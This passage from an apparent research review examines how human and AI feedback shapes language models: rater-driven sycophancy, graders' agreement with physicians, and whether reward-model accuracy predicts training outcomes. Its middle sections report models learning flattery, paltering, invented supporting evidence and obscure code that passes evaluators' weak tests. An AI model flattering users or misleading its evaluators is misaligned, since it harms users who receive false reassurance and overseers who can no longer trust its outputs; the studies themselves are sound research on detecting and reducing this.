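When the penalty is strong enough that the policy moves only a little, sycophancy rises if endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower. Under a weaker penalty, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Endorsing answers average only 0.15, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce endorsement. With $\tau = 1$ it does, from 30% to 24%, but with $\tau = 0.5$ endorsement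 rises to 55%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few answers that score 3.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the score gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the endorsing answer is positive. This average is taken over all pairs of an endorsing and a correcting answer. It can be negative even when raters choose the endorsing answer most of the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds is about −0.09, because the strong preference against the endorsing answer in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for it in the other nine.

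Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because they share the user's belief or, even when they don't, because agreement seems kinder. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, while hired raters often judge answers to someone else's question. Nobody has tested this conjecture directly.

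The researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, to a separate model. Drawing more answers made the selected one more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less likely to do so on the others.

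The proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \tau \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with a gap of 0.2, the penalty is also 0.2, which brings endorsement back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping it from becoming more sycophantic than the old model, though it doesn't make it less so. They didn't train a model with the correction, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

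Applying the penalty is harder. The developer needs a detector that distinguishes endorsement from politeness, and must also know which beliefs are false. On the ibuprofen question, a developer who knew the belief was false could have corrected the ratings directly. A policy may also learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses.

### Do raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong?

Agreeing with someone who is right is good behaviour, so a general preference for agreeable answers doesn't show that raters reward sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted on answers to their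 own prompts. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared answers for a project on differences in values. An AI grader, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it.

The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

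| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say raters teach models to flatter because they like agreement. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, and the calculation above shows that a much smaller preference can be enough to teach a model to flatter. Even ratings that reward agreement for good reasons may teach a reward model to favor agreement in general, if most users in the data are right.

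The Chatbot Arena results fit the conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own prompts. But the comparison can't establish this, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters.

Replacing people with an AI grader doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model on its rubric and another on a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a model trained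 with a neutral grader. The gap between a value and its opposite grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000, and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

These effects are small, and the researchers chose values that seemed likely to produce them. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can reward sycophancy, but not that most do.

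Some sycophancy comes from information in the prompt rather than from training signals. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to some of GPT-4o's sycophancy, as OpenAI suspected.

### A minority of users can change the answers everyone gets

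In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on users' reactions would learn to flatter those who want to hear that they are right and be frank with the others. A language model played the users, and their emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these simulated users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from zero to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

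They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of these posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seeking users did not change that figure, but each increase of ten percentage points in the share of such users raised it by three to four points.

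The increase was almost as large for people who didn't want validation. When at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group because it had no information during training about which users wanted validation. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly learned to flatter only those who wanted it.

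A developer might not notice the change, because the main trained models scored within about four points of the original on a standard test of sycophancy, even though their endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points. Adding a sycophancy test to the launch process, as OpenAI did, therefore helps only if the test covers the kind of agreement that training has encouraged. The experiment used small models and simulated users, so the size of the effect on real users is unknown.

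### When raters can't check the work

Raters can also approve of a bad answer because they cannot see its flaws. Training on their ratings might then teach a model to produce errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers.

One task was to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The other task was to write a program for a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

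The researchers trained models for the reading task with either a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, or one based on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, to imitate the checks of a hurried person. They compared people's verdicts on the models' answers before and after training, using 250 problems per task. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

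| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A majority vote would probably not have helped, since most verdicts were wrong.

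Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' answers. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

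### Was the experiment realistic?

Wen and colleagues argued that ordinary training can produce this by accident. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training, the code cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. The model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to score higher.

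Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the whole passage produced most of the gain. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original set-up, so the missing text can't fully explain that earlier decline.

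The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people who check real answers often lack the time or information to do it properly. This is true of some real tasks, but the original paper did not mention these limits, and a developer who noticed them would normally fix them. The reported increases are therefore poor estimates of what happens in ordinary training.

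The criticism also leaves part of the original claim untested. Chandna and colleagues examined only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. Their corrected model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than an untrained model's errors. A model can become both more accurate and more misleading if its remaining mistakes are ones people don't catch.

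Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on hired annotators' judgements.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to 10% for vague, evasive wording. These figures show that satisfaction can rise while candour falls, but they don't settle how strong the effect is or measure how many people came to believe something false.

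### Would more time, expertise or hindsight help?

Three minutes is too short to read the passages that Wen and colleagues used. At about 240 words a minute, reading one takes around 16 minutes, so an evaluator could get through only a fifth of it. Developers could allow raters more time, hire experts or wait to see how an answer turns out. (They could also give raters help from an AI system, which a later section discusses.)

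The most direct support for slower and more careful judgement comes from the same experiment. The correct answers on the reading task came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, and the full programming tests also came from people without one. When Wen and colleagues used these answers and tests to train models instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This shows that a better signal helps, but the researchers did not vary evaluators' time or skill, which they list as a limitation.

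Extra time does little to help people judge answers they cannot check. The task-specific reward model was based on judgements from people who had no time limit, but they had not seen the whole passage either. They had other aids for judging an argument, which the reward model lacked. Of the three set-ups, training on this signal increased false positives the most, although the missing passages make it impossible to say how much the judges themselves contributed to the increase.

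Experts help most with factual errors, as on the ibuprofen question. The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence for relying on them. Expert testers noticed something the A/B test had missed, but they couldn't say clearly what it was, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions.

Waiting for outcomes can reveal errors that nobody sees at first. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 of Meta's characters higher than usual, and only a week of real use showed that engagement had stalled. But a week's engagement is still a proxy, since people may keep coming back to a chatbot because it flatters them. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, and OpenAI reported no results for it in its two statements. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight during training, which avoids the wait but depends on how accurately the simulation predicts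 outcomes.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which answer deserves the credit or blame. Meta found that users skipped a useful question and rewarded the reply that came after it. Longer delays make the problem worse. A user who follows Answer B and takes ibuprofen with lisinopril might have higher blood pressure two months later, never suspect the chatbot's advice, and still remember the answer as helpful.

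## How closely do AI grades match expert judgement?

Experts catch errors that ordinary raters miss, but they are scarce and expensive, so developers often use an AI grader instead. To check the grader, they collect people's verdicts on a sample of answers, have the grader judge the same answers, and measure how often the verdicts match. They also measure how often people agree with each other, because a grader can't match everyone when they disagree.

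In 2023, researchers found that language models judging chatbot conversations agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result helped make AI grading common. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) note that this result raises the question of whether the task itself or the particular grader limits agreement.

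### The HealthBench grader

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a collection of realistic health conversations, with criteria that physicians wrote for judging the replies. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI checked the grader against physicians' judgements on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Of the project's 262 physicians, 186 gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Typically two physicians judged each case.

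The physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict equal weight:

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

For a verdict $c$, $TP_c$ counts the cases where both the grader and the physician gave it, $FP_c$ those where only the grader did, and $FN_c$ those where only the physician did. A grader that always answers "met" gets an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the same grader to assess Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

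OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, since both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. This is a low standard, because physicians agree only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which implies a raw agreement of about 77%. Two physicians who each answered "met" 77% of the time at random would agree on 65% of cases, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. OpenAI's range is lower than 77%, probably because its measure gives less credit for agreeing on the common verdict.

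Few of these splits come from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Developers could therefore get a more reliable reference by writing clearer cases.

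### Do newer graders beat physicians?

Newer graders appear to do better than physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians judged whether a reply met each criterion, and a group centred on the project's physician co-authors settled their disagreements. Nine grader set-ups had macro F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851 against the settled verdicts, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

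This comparison favours the graders, because they were scored against a corrected reference, while each physician was scored against another fallible physician. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, so if their errors were independent, each was right about 86% of the time, by the calculation in the section on raters. The graders' macro F1 scores can be roughly compared with that figure, because about half the criteria were met, which makes macro F1 close to plain accuracy. By this estimate, the best graders were about as good as one physician, and the weakest, GPT-6.1-Sol, was worse.

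Hisada and colleagues also report how well the physicians matched the settled verdicts. The first physician on each case scored 0.858 and the second 0.898, both higher than any of the nine graders. This comparison favours the physicians because their verdicts helped form the settled ones.

A fairer method is to judge each physician by the verdicts of the others. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each of three senior physicians with the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. But the pass mark for the AI grader was lenient. The grader passed if its macro F1 reached the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with less data, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

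Sometimes the human ratings used as a baseline contain almost no information about which responses are better. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians rated simulated conversations in which an AI system explained care to patients leaving hospital. One physician gave top marks for clarity in 42 of 45 cases. The physicians agreed that the conversations were good but couldn't reliably rank them. The AI grader's agreement with the physicians was "comparable" to their agreement with each other, but this doesn't show that the grader can tell a better conversation from a worse one, which training requires.

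### A test for replacing human raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces the loose standard of "about as good as people" with a statistical test. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well the AI grader and the omitted person match the remaining annotators.

For annotator $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the grader matches the others at least as well as $j$ does. Let $\rho_j^h$ be the share on which $j$ matches them at least as well as the grader does. Ties count towards both. The null and alternative hypotheses are

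$$H_0: \rho_j^f \le \rho_j^h - \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: \rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a physician does at least as well as the grader on 85% of items, and the grader does at least as well as the physician on 70%. The gap of 0.15 is within the 0.2 margin for experts, so the grader could pass despite being somewhat worse. It would fail if the annotator were a crowd worker, because the margin would be only 0.1. To pass overall, the grader needs a statistically significant result against at least half the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

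The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are often enough, though a margin of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. Results can differ within a single task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a test for datasets in which different people label different items. They take three human labels per item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement among the three falls by more than a set margin. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used the prompting method that worked best for it.

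The table shows panel agreement before and after Gemini-3.1 Pro replaced one of the three people. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| What people judged | Three people | Two people and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Moral judgements | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Choice between two chat answers | 0.28 | 0.33 |
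| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Every model tested passed on the restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, so a developer can't assume that a grader validated on one task will work on another.

Passing this test is also weak evidence when people barely agree with each other, because its margin grows as they disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

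### Consistent grades can be wrong

Having a grader score the same answer several times is an easy way to check its consistency, but it doesn't show whether the scores are right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people give 300 answers marks out of 100, and had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score every time on 97.3% of answers and Qwen on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA scored the answers 23 points higher than people did on average, and its scores for mathematics were almost unrelated to people's.

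Both graders are old and small, and all the answers came from a tiny model, so the low correlations don't apply to current graders. The human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between their scores.

A more demanding check is to change something that shouldn't affect the grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents software that adds blank lines or spaces to an answer, rewords it, or changes its length without changing its content. It also makes changes that should alter the grade, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rules.

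Researchers tested four models as graders on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. Three of the benchmarks included formatting tests, and on two of those three, the formatting tests produced the lowest average scores. Graders were less stable when they marked school essays from 1 to 6 than when they gave yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers also edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each included a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations, and the other three graders caught 14 each. Most tests used only ten items, so a single item changed a score by ten percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all four graders. The results are more useful for deciding which weaknesses to test for than for estimating how common they are.

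### Order, length and familiar text

Graders that compare two answers can favour one because it comes first or second. For *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building medical language models, researchers showed several graders each pair of answers in both orders. On 576 pairs on which clinicians had agreed, swapping the order changed Gemma-4-31B's verdict about 10% of the time and Nemotron-3.5's more than 20% of the time. In later comparisons between models, swapping the order changed the verdict of another grader, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on 11% to 65% of questions, depending on the models compared. The researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie, which removes the bias towards one position but also discards information.

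Length has a smaller but still important effect. When Gemma compared the project's best model with a rival, the correlation between Gemma's preference and the answers' relative length was only 0.13. But one of the project's smaller models usually wrote more than twice as much as the model it was built from. Its win rate against that model was 75% overall and 60% when the two answers were of similar length. This suggests that length explains part of the model's apparent improvement, although only 42 questions had answers of similar length, and longer answers may be better because they contain more.

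A grader may also favour its own text or that of a related model. To account for this, Hisada and colleagues reported a second grader's ranking of any model that shared a developer with the first grader. *MeditronFO* allows a rough check, because Gemma judged answers from MedGemma, a medical model from the same family, against those of an unrelated model. Gemma gave MedGemma a win rate of 59%, while Qwen3.8-27B gave it 71% and Muse-Glimmer 58%. These rates show no sign that Gemma favoured MedGemma, although one comparison can't rule out such a bias elsewhere.

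### Why matching people on average is not enough

Average agreement can hide a type of question that the grader always gets wrong. Suppose 2% of health questions involve drug interactions and the grader misjudges every one. Its overall agreement falls by at most two percentage points. A random validation sample of 100 questions will usually contain only one to three questions about drug interactions, and has a 13% chance of containing none. But a policy trained against this grader would receive the wrong reward on every such question, such as one about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril.

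Agreement varies by criterion. In the *MeditronFO* tests, Gemma's kappa with clinicians was between 0.57 and 0.61 for clinical soundness, fit to the context, appropriate confidence and clarity. For safety it was only 0.31, even on pairs where the clinicians agreed on which answer was safer.

AI graders that agree with experts at similar average rates can lead to opposite conclusions. Gemma, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer matched the clinicians on 76%, 75% and 71% of pairs. When they compared one of the project's models with the model it was built from, they gave the new model win rates of 51%, 34% and 71%. A developer would conclude from Gemma's grades that the training had made no difference, from Qwen3.8-27B's that it had done harm, and from Muse-Glimmer's that it had helped a great deal.

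Human annotators can make the same errors as an AI grader. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for tasks with fixed categories, a grader does best on their test by always predicting the label most annotators chose. If most annotators wrongly label ibuprofen and lisinopril as safe to take together, a grader that repeats their mistake scores higher than one that gives the correct label.

A grader can apply a criterion exactly as written and still reward the wrong answer, because criteria written by experts can be wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench criteria. One criterion deducted points for correct first aid, and in another pair, one rewarded stopping a medication while the other penalised it. Criteria that are right in one country can also be wrong in another. In a chest-pain case, criteria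 translated directly into Japanese still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies earned credit for telling the user whom to call, but 48 did after physicians put in the Japanese number.

### Do different graders make the same mistakes?

Developers sometimes use several graders in the hope that their errors will cancel out, as independent errors among human raters would. *MeditronFO* combined the verdicts of Gemma, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer by majority vote. Leaving out ties, each grader alone matched the clinicians on about 85% or 86% of pairs. If their errors were independent, the majority vote should match on about 94%, but it matched on only 86%, almost no better than a single grader. The graders may have learned the same false information, or they may all be guessing on the same difficult pairs.

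Tiwari's two graders also made related errors. Their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, so if they had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). It was 0.531, so most of their agreement came from shared departures from human judgement. After removing the part of each grader's scores that the human average predicts, the correlation between them is still about 0.48.

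*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample of 21 graders and 50,013 pairs of answers. Two graders agreed with each other 74.0% of the time on average, but a grader agreed with the reference labels only 66.5% of the time on the quarter of the pairs held out for testing. If most graders chose the reference answer on every pair, they could not agree with each other more often than with the reference. For example, if 80% of graders chose it, two random graders would agree only about 68% of the time. Most graders must therefore have rejected the reference answer on some pairs.

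Not all of these are mistakes, because many of the pairs have no objectively better answer. The graders may share preferences that differ from those behind the labels. Cao and colleagues had the graders compare each pair on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and used some of the reference labels to learn how to weight each quality. This raised agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% without retraining any grader, so part of the mismatch came from how the graders weighted the qualities. The graders also differed on facts. When two of them preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

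Models can share leanings even when they match the human baseline. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, older models agreed with physicians 57.9% of the time and physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time, so by the usual standard the models did as well as a physician. But the models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, so a developer who used one model to confirm another's verdict would often get agreement that a physician would not have given.

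### Where AI graders have the advantage

AI graders can check far more answers than experts can. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 search summaries against 41,180 criteria. A physician who spent one minute on each criterion would need almost 700 hours.

An AI grader applies its criteria more consistently than a group of people does. When Hisada and colleagues ran their main grader three times, any two runs agreed on 92% to 94% of items, while two physicians agreed on 76%. This consistency makes small differences between models easier to detect, as long as the criteria are right.

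On some tasks, an AI grader is a better source of labels than another person from the same pool. In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed Omar and colleagues' test with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the model raised the panel's agreement. Every model raised agreement on the restaurant reviews, which crowd workers had labelled. Higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy, but accuracy could be checked directly on an image-labelling dataset with known answers, where people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

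AI graders can, on average, agree with specialists about as often as another specialist does. In the *MeditronFO* project, an individual clinician matched the most common verdict of the other clinicians 58% of the time, and Gemma matched it 62% of the time. These figures cover all 1,325 pairs that two or more clinicians had reviewed, including those they disagreed about.

Better questions can improve a grader even if the model stays the same. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke broad standards for health advice into specific yes-or-no questions. The grader's kappa with a panel of six experts rose from 0.43 under an existing method to 0.79. Asking whether an answer warns about kidney damage leaves less room for the grader's own preferences than asking whether the answer is good.

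## Does a more accurate grader train a better model?

Developers could choose between graders by training a model with each one and comparing the results, but this is too expensive to do often. Instead, they usually compare the graders' accuracy and assume that the most accurate one will train the best model. Experiments since 2024 show that accuracy helps, but that it often fails to predict which of several good graders will train the best model.

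### How developers test reward models

The usual test of a reward model is a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The model scores both answers, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better one scores higher. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind, with pairs that cover chat, reasoning and safety.

Guessing gives a score of 50% on such a test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers that to 25% on most of its 1,865 prompts by setting one correct answer against three wrong ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. One part of the benchmark has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every real colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green.

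### Does accuracy predict training results?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They then measured a policy's improvement when it used a substitute, as a share of the improvement available from the true standard.

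Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, since reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. A correlation of 0.64 means accuracy explains about 41% of the variation. The setup probably made accuracy look more predictive than it usually is, because the reward models differed only in how many random errors their training data contained, whereas public reward models also differ in their systematic biases.

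Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used direct preference optimisation to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine leading reward models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models blind, casting 12,190 votes. The best one scored 1216 and the original model 1178, which means that users would prefer the best one to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The model trained with InternLM2-20B scored 1173, while the one trained with the smaller InternLM2-7B scored 1204, although the larger reward model was slightly better at picking out correct answers.

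The researchers compared 12 metrics across 12 domains to see which best predicted these scores. The best predictor was plain accuracy on pairs that people had voted on, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker domains predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak domain. Rankings on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their reward models to that benchmark.

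With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many metrics will look good partly by luck. The pairs and the final votes also came from the same website. The result therefore shows that reward models that predict Arena votes well help train models that win those votes, which is a different goal from giving correct information about ibuprofen.

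### What later benchmarks found

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The link was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

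Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in training because they came from a different model family than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise developers to copy the method behind a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a still weaker link. They trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. In *R-Align* (2026), two AI graders had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the training reward rose steadily with both. The model trained with one grader kept improving on tests of general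 skills, while the performance of the model trained with the other collapsed.

A benchmark may predict training results better when it matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores predict results better than other benchmarks do. In both cases, however, the benchmark's own developers chose the comparison.

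There is evidence that more accurate grading leads to better training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a way of writing rubrics that made grading more accurate. The rubrics also produced the best policies when the researchers used them to train three models. GPT-4.1-mini graded during training and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect preferences the two graders share.

### A less accurate grader with slightly better results

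Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the format of a grader's verdicts affected its accuracy and the performance of the models trained with it. For each criterion in a rubric, the grader either judged whether an answer met it or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small models on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

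When GPT-OSS-20B was the grader, marks out of 10 were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four combinations of model and subject, but training on the marks produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker grader, marks were more accurate in three of the four combinations but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven gains ranged from 0.005 to 0.032, and the one loss was 0.002. Several gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Another AI grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the final policies. It comes from the same family as the grader used in training and was one of the three models that supplied the reference verdicts for measuring grader accuracy. No physician or scientist checked whether the answers had improved.

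The two accuracy figures also measure different things. A yes-or-no verdict counts as right if it matches the majority of the three reference models. For marks, Zhang and colleagues used

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - q_i|$$

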